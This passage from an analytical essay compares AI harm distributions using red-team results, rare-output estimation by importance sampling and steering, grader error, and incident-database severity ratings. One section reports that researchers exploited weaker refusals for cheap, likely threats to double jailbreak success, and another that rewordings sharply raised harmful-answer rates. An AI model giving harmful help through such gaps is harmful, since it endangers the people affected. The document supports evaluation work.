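| Worst 10% | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
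| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The share of safe responses is higher than under Safe RLHF for five of the seven weightings and lower for the other two, although Chittepu and colleagues describe it as consistently higher. Four of the seven weightings have a higher mean cost. The weighted gains are on different scales, so only their signs can be compared between rows.

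The result is clearest for the model trained on the worst 10% of responses. Its average cost in that tail is lower than under Safe RLHF, but its overall mean cost is higher, and both differences are several times the variation between runs. If the estimates are right, the two cost distributions cross, and neither the first-order nor the stop-loss order can rank them. The weighting was meant to reduce cost in the tail even if cost rose elsewhere, and the training had that effect.

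On HarmBench, five of the seven models won more often than they lost against Safe RLHF. The margin was several times the variation between runs for the power weighting, and somewhat larger than it for the exponential weighting. Results for the other three of these five varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage. The win rates also don't measure severity, so a model could win most comparisons by small amounts and lose a few very badly.

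The costs have no natural unit. The cost model learns from pairwise judgements, and the difference between two costs is the log-odds that an annotator would call one response more harmful than the other. A large difference therefore means that people would agree on which response is worse, but that response may be only slightly worse. Any increasing change to this scale preserves first-order comparisons, but it can change comparisons of means and tail averages.

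### From prompt severity to response severity

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts to cover four kinds of content (sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence) at four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the other 961, with content filters off. Annotators then labelled the severity of each prompt and each response separately.

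Responses were less severe than their prompts in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the equally severe responses (364 of 447) were safe responses to safe prompts. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 received a less severe response, 83 an equally severe one and 8 a more severe one.

| Severity | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low or worse | 68.3% | 11.3% |
| Medium or worse | 49.4% | 3.7% |
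| High | 27.5% | 0.6% |

The responses are lower than the prompts at every threshold, so in this sample they are less harmful by first-order dominance. But this compares prompts with responses, and the shares of cases where harm went down, stayed the same or went up cannot show whether one model dominates another.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 prompts, of which 61 are high-severity and 39 are safe. Each model lowers the severity of all 61 high-severity prompts, leaves 36 of the safe prompts unchanged and raises the severity of the other 3.

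| Model | Response to the 61 high prompts | Response to the 3 raised prompts | Low or worse | Medium or worse | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Medium | Low | 64 | 61 | 0 |
| Y | Safe | High | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | Safe | Low | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three have the same 61/36/3 split, but Z dominates both X and Y, while X and Y cross. The split records the direction of each change but not its size or where it ended.

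Hu and colleagues could not compare GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 directly because the two models answered different prompts. After adjusting for prompt severity, they estimated that 11.8% of GPT-4's responses and 11.2% of GPT-5.1's were harmful at any level, a difference well within sampling error. They also gave six other models the same 600 public prompts and had GPT-5 grade the responses.

| Model | Severity raised | Harmful responses | On harmful prompts | On safe prompts |
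|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 9.7% | 20.2% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.8% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-4.1 raised severity least often, but gpt-oss-120b gave the fewest harmful responses. Grok-4 gave harmful responses significantly more often than each of the others, so if the grades are right, it cannot dominate any of them on these prompts. Whether any of them dominates Grok-4 also depends on the medium and high thresholds.

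### Weighting severity by the chance of execution

Chen and colleagues' *Expected Harm* score weights the severity of each threat by its likelihood, which they model from its execution cost. They found that models refuse unlikely threats with high execution costs more firmly than likely threats with low ones. They exploited this pattern to raise the success rates of existing jailbreaks by up to a factor of two. When they looked for the cause inside the models, they found a representation of severity but no distinguishable representation of execution cost.

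This is useful evidence about where refusals are weak. It also shows why counting refused prompts can mislead, because a model might refuse most of the alarming requests and still help with those people are more likely to carry out. But the likelihoods are modelled from costs, and nobody has checked them against records of attempted crimes.

Multiplying severity by likelihood loses information needed to compare distributions of harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will use a response, and that using it would cause 50 units of harm. Multiplying gives a score of 5, the same as for a response certain to cause 5 units. The harm distribution should record the first response as 50 with probability 0.10 and zero otherwise.

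A score that multiplies severity by likelihood replaces each uncertain harm with its average. By Strassen's pairing, the distribution of scores is below the distribution of harms in the convex order. If the likelihoods are right, the scores give the correct mean but understate the tail, so comparing models by the upper quantiles of their scores could give the wrong answer. Keeping severity and likelihood in separate columns avoids this problem.

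### Estimating rare outputs by importance sampling

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model almost always refuses may occasionally draw a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models 10,000 times each. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

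| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen at first, but more after about 1,000 attempts per request. If one model's risk per request were lower by first-order dominance, that model's expected number of requests answered harmfully would be lower at any number of attempts. The reversal therefore suggests that the two risk distributions cross.

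Brute force on this scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of output x under the model being tested, q(x) its probability under the unsafe model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k outputs is

(1/k) × the sum of (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x).

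Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in five. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely under the unsafe version, each one gets a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimated rate for the tested model is 100 × (1/2,000)/500 = 1/10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. With 500 outputs from the tested model, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer would be about 5%.

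Real weights vary between outputs, so the precision is lower than in this example. The unsafe model should be as similar to the tested one as possible to keep this variation small. Angell and colleagues create the unsafe model by activation steering. They take the average difference in the model's internal activity between unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it to that activity while the model writes. They can also blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe model write the first few words and the tested model the rest. They select the settings with a search that uses a tenth of the requests.

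The estimates matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities on the order of 1 in 10,000. The evidence is strongest for more common outputs. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 brute-force attempts produce one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. A run with exactly one harmful answer is compatible with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so such a run is a poor check on another method. Some published estimates are far smaller, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

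The method can also miss a whole class of harmful outputs. It is unbiased as long as the unsafe model can produce everything that the tested model can. But if half of the harmful probability lies in outputs that the unsafe model almost never produces, a sample of 500 outputs will usually contain none of them. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and bootstrapping that sample will not reveal the error.

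A full severity curve needs the exceedance probability at each of the judge's levels, not only at 0.75. An analyst can estimate these probabilities from the same weighted outputs by letting h(x) mark the outputs above each level. Replacing h(x) with the amount by which the score exceeds t gives the stop-loss transform. However, Angell and colleagues tuned the unsafe model to produce answers at 0.75 or above, and it might still produce too few at the top level for a reliable estimate. The analyst would also need a realistic mix of requests and a judge whose levels correspond to amounts of harm.

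Steering also requires access to a model's weights, which outside evaluators may not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the case where they lack this access, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is further work on estimating rare events.

### When the scorer is wrong

Automated judges often disagree with people and with one another. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), three judges of jailbreak success had a kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

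Hu and colleagues checked their GPT-5 grader against 5,000 human labels, one per response in each of the four categories. The grader was right 93% of the time, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because people marked only 146 labels as harmful. The grader found 70 of these, missed 76 and wrongly marked another 233 as harmful. It therefore reported about twice as many harmful labels as people did, and more than three quarters of its reports were wrong.

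Errors like these make the differences between models look smaller than they are. Suppose two models produce harmful content at rates of 1% and 2%. With this grader's error rates, the measured rates would be about 5.2% and 5.7%. The order is still right, but a dominance test would need far more data to detect the gap.

The order can also be wrong if the grader's errors depend on how a model writes. Almost half of the grader's mistakes involved educational or explanatory text, so a model that explains more may look more harmful without being so. Hu and colleagues note that some apparent increases in severity in their six-model comparison came from faithful historical or educational answers. An evaluator can check for this by having people label a random sample of each model's responses and then estimating the grader's error rates for each model.

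False alarms distort estimates of rare events the most. If a model's true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, brute-force sampling gives a rate of about 11 in 10,000. Importance sampling can be even more sensitive to false alarms. In the example with 500 outputs, a harmless output has a weight of about 1.25, because the tested model writes such outputs more often than the unsafe one. A single false alarm would add 1.25/500 to the estimate, which is 25 times the probability being estimated.

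The usefulness of human labels depends on how severity is defined. In the Microsoft data, annotators gave a high severity rating to a response with safety advice about bondage equipment because it contained detailed instructions in a sexual context. This rating follows the guidelines, which base severity on how explicit the content is. A curve of such labels describes the severity of text, but a reader could easily mistake it for a curve of injuries.

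### Which prompts, and how often?

A red-team sample describes the attacks that somebody tried, and a different mix of prompts can change which model looks safer. In the comparison of six models, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful responses to 7.4% of harmful prompts and 8.6% of safe ones, compared with 17.2% and 6.3% for GPT-4.1. Nearly half of the prompts were harmful, so gpt-oss-120b did better overall. But the 600 prompts were not meant to resemble ordinary use, and if fewer than about 19% had been harmful, GPT-4.1 would have done better at the same rates. This reversal is far from certain, because the difference on safe prompts amounts to only a handful of responses.

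The IBM toxicity rankings depend on the mix of prompts in the same way. MPT 30B did best on toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B did best on non-toxic ones. MPT also ranked first overall, but the team chose an even split of toxic and non-toxic prompts for that ranking.

An evaluator who does not know the mix of prompt types can compare the models on each type separately. If one model's exceedance curve is nowhere higher than the other's on any type, it is nowhere higher for any mixture of those types, because the overall curve is a weighted average of the curves for each type. The same is true of stop-loss transforms. This requirement is demanding, and the result covers only the types of prompt that the evaluator included.

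A small change in wording can matter more than the choice between models. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Testing only one wording per request could therefore miss most of the risk from ordinary users asking in their own words.

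Angell and colleagues also used 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate. If a fraction F of requests have a risk no greater than some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. They split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the 70% also appeared in the 30% with different wording. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but it is much weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

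*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates annual risk using the inputs an analyst needs to get from test results to harm in use: the number of harmful attempts, the distribution of effort people put into them, the probability of success over time with and without safeguards, and the expected damage per success. Because expected damage is an average, the simulation can't show how much of the risk comes from a few very damaging successes. Drawing the damage of each success from a severity distribution would produce distributions of annual harm that analysts could compare using the stop-loss order. Red-team tests cannot supply that severity distribution because they end when the model has answered.

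## What incident records show about the distribution of harm

Incident records, unlike red-team tests, start from reported harm. The AI Incident Database collects these reports, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's 10 June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents.

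Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, for a total of 44,940. The ratings cover ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the description. For example, a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for direct harm from malicious content.

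### How the tracker rates severity

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that calls the language model Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The first call summarizes the reports and lists the harms. The second rates their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes its severity scale as running from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), although the export also contains zeros. The current version rates an incident 1 for any type of harm that nobody reported. Of the 1,498 ratings for direct financial harm, 1,166 are 1, and many of those incidents, such as fake election videos, probably had nothing to do with money. A harm category's severity curve therefore reflects both how often recorded incidents involve that harm and how severe it is.

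Mylius, who designed the scale, does not claim that a given level means the same amount of harm in different categories. Using the ratings to rank privacy harm against physical harm requires assuming that it does. The ratings are better suited to comparing one kind of harm across years or types of system.

Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differs from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.31. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a very small sample.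 Kappa also tends to be low when most ratings are the same, so the experts may have agreed about most of the harmless cases.

Rating errors matter most at the top of the scale. Only ten incidents are rated 5 for direct financial harm. If the tool wrongly gave a 5 to one incident in 100, it would add about 15 false ones.

Severity remains uncertain even when people code the incidents. Pairs of annotators rated about 100 incidents on an earlier scale, shown in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. They rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 unclear. If all 16 unclear incidents were severe, the severe total would rise from 6 to 22. The definitions also include near misses, so an event that almost killed someone can count as severe. In a separate field for whether harm occurred, the annotators marked 44 incidents unclear. A later taxonomy separates actual from possible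 harm, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 incidents classified under it.

### The AI Harmonics score

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for harms whose severity is only ranked. The analyst puts M severity levels in order and finds the share of cases at each. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of cases at or below level k against k/M, with straight lines between the points. A higher score means more cases are near the top of the scale.

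Suppose 50% of cases are at the lowest of three levels, 30% at the middle and 20% at the highest. The curve's average height over these three groups is 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6, so the area is

0.5 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 3/6 + 0.2 × 5/6 = 0.40.

The same answer comes from a simpler formula, (average level − 1/2)/M. The average level here is 1.7, and (1.7 − 0.5)/3 = 0.40.

The simpler formula for the score is a rescaled average of the level numbers, so it treats every step between levels as equal, although Vei and colleagues present the score as a way to avoid assuming numerical distances. On the tracker's six-level scale, a category with every incident at level 2 scores 0.417. A category with 80% of incidents at level 1 and 20% at level 5 scores 0.383, so it looks less severe despite its catastrophic incidents. The score always agrees with first-order dominance when one category dominates another, but it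 also ranks pairs whose curves cross.

Vei and colleagues showed that their score and the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk research, are linear functions of each other. This guarantees a strong correlation between the two, so the correlation they found provides no independent support for their score, although they took it as confirmation.

Vei and colleagues mainly used 816 annotations from AIAAIC, another repository of AI incidents. The annotations record who was harmed but not how badly, so they ranked nine groups of victims, from artists (lowest) to the general public (highest), in an order they describe as illustrative. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51. The score depends only on the victim's group, so a worker's death scores lower than a bruise to a member of the general public.

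They tested how sensitive the scores were in three ways:

- Allowing any order of the groups gave a range of 0.13 to 0.86 for both political and physical harm, and 0.35 to 0.67 for financial harm.
- Swapping neighbouring groups one, two or five times barely changed the ranking of harms, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.
- Deleting up to 80% of annotations at random left political harm with the highest score.

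The ranking is therefore stable under mild disagreement about which groups matter most, but not under strong disagreement. Nine groups form 36 pairs, and five swaps between neighbours can reverse at most five of them. The deletion test shows the effect of having less data, but not the effect of selective reporting, because random deletion leaves each group's expected share unchanged.

### A ranking turned upside down

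Giudici and colleagues first calculated the AI Harmonics score for each category and pathway in the tracker's export. They then used Lorenz zonoids, which extend the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once.

Each category has a table with a row for each rating from 1 to 5 and a column for each pathway. Each cell is the number of incidents with that rating and pathway. Each of the 32 possible subsets of the rows gives a point, whose coordinates are the share of the rows and the share of each column's incidents that the subset contains. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that includes all of these points. For financial harm, the row for rating 1 is a fifth of the rows but contains about 78% of the incidents in the direct column.

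Two indices summarize how uneven the table is. The relative distance-Gini divides each column by its average and then adds up the straight-line distances between rows:

R = (1/150) × the sum of the distances over all ordered pairs of rows.

The 150 is 2 × 3 columns × 5² rows. The volume-Gini is based on the volume of a related shape. In the table below, the average rating is 6 times the direct score, minus 0.5.

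| Harm category | Direct score | Average direct rating | Relative distance-Gini | Volume-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 | 0.6584 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 | 0.6557 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 | 0.6428 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 | 0.6258 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 | 0.6001 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 | 0.5538 |
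| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 | 0.5423 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 | 0.5374 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 | 0.5250 |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 | 0.4985 |

The volume-Gini ranks the categories in the reverse order of the direct score. The distance-Gini does the same, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places.

The scores and the Gini indices differ mainly because a Gini index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five ratings. A high value here means that most incidents have the same rating, not that a few uses cause most of the harm. Giudici and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the scores treating each pathway separately while the Gini indices combine them, but a Gini index of the direct column alone would also be high for environmental harm.

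Suppose every incident has the same rating in all three pathways. Dividing each column by its average then gives one row of (5, 5, 5) and four rows of (0, 0, 0). The distance between the full row and an empty one is 5√3, or 8.66. Eight ordered pairs are this far apart, so R is 8 × 8.66/150 = 0.462. R is the same whether every incident is negligible or catastrophic.

Environmental harm has an index of 0.4612, almost exactly this value, because nearly all of its ratings are 1. Swapping the rows for ratings 1 and 5 would rate almost every incident as an environmental catastrophe without changing either index. Most ratings in the export are low, so a category with more severe incidents has its ratings spread over more levels, which lowers its Gini index.

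The table also loses some of the joint information it was meant to preserve, because it counts ratings in each pathway separately. It doesn't show whether the incidents with severe direct harm are the ones with severe inferred harm.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher index does not by itself mean greater absolute severity, higher prevalence, more people affected or greater importance to society. They still suggest that categories with high values may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. The export gives no reason to examine environmental harm more closely. For an older version of the data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. There may be good reasons to worry about AI's environmental effects that the tracker does not capture, because it rates individual incidents, not diffuse harms that build up over many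 events.

### An illustration with partial counts

Neither study tests first-order dominance or the stop-loss order. Either test would require the number of incidents at each rating. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues give the counts at ratings 1 and 5 (1,166 and 10) but not at 0, 2, 3 or 4. They give no counts for the other categories.

The published figures are still enough to compare direct environmental and financial harm. The comparison is only an illustration, because it ignores Mylius's warning about comparing levels across categories. It also treats ratings of 0 and 1 as equally harmless.

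The direct environmental score implies that the 1,498 ratings add up to 1,497, so the total points above 1 must be one fewer than the number of zeros. Giudici and colleagues also report a distance index that is not divided by column averages, and the ratio of the two indices implies about 16 zeros for environmental harm across the three pathways. Even if all of them were in the direct pathway, its ratings would have a total of only about 15 points above 1.

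| Rating or higher | Environmental, at most | Financial, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 300 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |

In these ratings, financial harm therefore first-order dominates environmental harm, although environmental harm has a higher Gini index. Environmental harm is also lower in the stop-loss order under any increasing numerical coding that gives 0 and 1 the same value.

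Malicious content and financial harm are harder to compare. If each step on the scale adds one unit of harm, malicious content has the higher mean, 1.65 against 1.34, so it cannot be below financial harm in the stop-loss order. If each step above 1 instead multiplies the harm by ten, a 0 still counts as zero, a 1 as 1 unit and a 5 as 10,000. The mean for financial harm is then between about 78 and 125. The mean for malicious content could be as low as 7 if none of its ratings exceeds 2, or about 1,630 if almost all of those above 1 are 5s. Both are compatible with its published direct score. Without the counts at ratings 2 to 5, we cannot tell which category has the higher mean under this coding, or whether their stop-loss curves cross.

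### Which incidents enter the record

Even with complete counts, these comparisons would describe recorded incidents, which are not a random sample of all incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that voluntary reporting introduces sampling bias.

Selective reporting can create dominance where none exists. Suppose a famous company and an obscure one each cause 900 minor incidents and 100 severe ones. Reporters cover half of the severe incidents at both companies, but they cover half of the minor incidents at the famous company and only 5% at the obscure one. The record then contains 450 minor and 50 severe incidents for the famous company, and 45 minor and 50 severe for the obscure one. Severe incidents make up 10% of the first record and 53% of the second, so the famous company looks safer by first-order dominance, although it looks worse by number of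 incidents.

It can also reverse a real ranking, even if reporters treat both systems alike. Suppose two systems are used equally often and cause 100 incidents each.

| System | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Severe share of all incidents | Severe share if minor ones go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 50% |

X is less harmful than Y by first-order dominance, but among the recorded incidents it looks more harmful.

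Counting recorded incidents per use, instead of taking shares of the record, avoids this reversal. X then has 50 recorded incidents at moderate or above and Y has 80, and both have 40 severe ones. In general, if both systems have the same reporting probabilities, and these never fall as severity rises, first-order dominance per use carries over to the expected records. This is because the expected number of recorded incidents per use above a threshold is the average of a function of severity that is zero up to the threshold, equals the reporting probability above it, and therefore never decreases.

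Differences in how incidents are reported for each system can still hide dominance. Suppose X causes 100 minor and 10 severe incidents per million uses, and Y causes 200 and 20. If reporters record every incident for X, but only 40% of the minor incidents and all of the severe ones for Y, the record shows 110 incidents for X, 10 of them severe, and 100 for Y, 20 of them severe. X then has more recorded incidents overall but fewer severe ones, so the two curves cross.

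### How many uses lie behind each incident?

Calculating incidents per use requires knowing the exposure, the number of uses from which the incidents came, but incident databases rarely record it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 entries added between May and July 2026, including at least six about Waymo's robotaxis and two about Zoox's. If Waymo's cars drove more than three times as far as Zoox's over the relevant period, six incidents would be a lower rate per distance driven than two, but the entries do not include the distances.

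An analyst without exposure data can still work out which conclusions would follow from different amounts of use. Suppose the record contains 60 incidents for X, including 3 severe ones, and 20 for Y, including 2 severe ones. X has 3 times as many incidents in total and 1.5 times as many severe ones.

| Uses of X relative to Y | Recorded harm per use |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times or fewer | Y is no more harmful at either threshold |
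| Between 1.5 and 3 times | The curves cross |
| 3 times or more | X is no more harmful at either threshold |

Somebody who knows only roughly how widely each system is used may be able to rule out two of these rows.

### Duplicates and changing coverage

The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same incident under one number, which removes the simplest duplicates. But editors still have to decide what counts as one incident. In Atherton's list, fake airport videos of voters supporting Kosovo's Albin Kurti and similar videos of voters opposing him have separate numbers, while Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users has only one.

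Duplicate records distort a severity curve when severe events are duplicated more often than minor ones. If 10 of 100 events are severe, and each severe event has three records while each minor one has one, the severe share rises from 10% to 25%. Splitting one disaster into many small incidents, such as by counting the Hugging Face agents separately, lowers the severe share.

Coverage depends on what editors choose to research. At least 15 of the 148 new entries are about Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred. If most of these videos have low severity ratings, that one project would lower the average severity of the 148 entries.

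Editors also added some incidents several years after they happened, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that counts for past years keep changing. A comparison of 2021 with 2025 could therefore give a different answer next year just because editors had added more old incidents.

The mix of incidents has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of the total. Its harm ratings for toxic and malicious content have also risen over seven years. These ratings can rise without any particular type of system becoming more harmful. If deepfakes replace incidents without malicious content in the record, the severity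 curve for malicious content rises even if the harm from a typical deepfake stays the same.

Another database could give a different curve for the same period. The OECD monitor, which draws on news data, lists about 16,358 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One OECD entry is an open letter in which economists and technology leaders warn about job losses. Counting such warnings as harmless events would make the average entry look much less severe.

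### Is the tail of AI harm heavy?

Atherton's list gives some evidence about the tail of harm measured in money instead of ratings. At least seven titles mention a sum, ranging from about $2,000 that a man in Indore lost to a cloned voice to $75 million in proceeds linked to scam networks. Ignoring currency differences, the largest sum is about 98% of the total, but it is partly so large because it counts the proceeds of many scams as one entry. A cryptocurrency scam that took nearly $1 million from an Ontario senior makes up about 73% of the other six sums combined.

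A heavy tail would produce numbers like these, but so would a lighter tail combined with selective reporting. Suppose losses have a tail index of 1.5 and the chance that a loss is reported grows with the square root of its size, so a loss 100 times as large is ten times as likely to be recorded. Over the range where this holds, the recorded losses have a tail index of 1. An analyst using those records could conclude that the mean loss is infinite when it is finite.

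The heavy tail of nuclear losses suggests that AI harm may be heavy-tailed too, though cyber attacks and operational failures (breakdowns in processes, people or systems) might seem closer to AI incidents. But Vei and colleagues point out that researchers in both fields often use ranked scales because loss figures are scarce, and a tail index can't be estimated from ranks.

The analogy to AI is unproven because losses grow in different ways. A false facial-recognition match that leads to a wrongful arrest mainly harms one person, whereas a scam platform can defraud thousands. TIME notes that the AI Incident Database groups together technologies as different as chatbots and autonomous vehicles. If only one of them has a heavy tail, the pooled data will eventually show it, and an analyst could wrongly attribute it to the others. Estimating the tails separately would require losses in a common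 unit, a consistent rule for what counts as one event, and enough large losses for each type of system.
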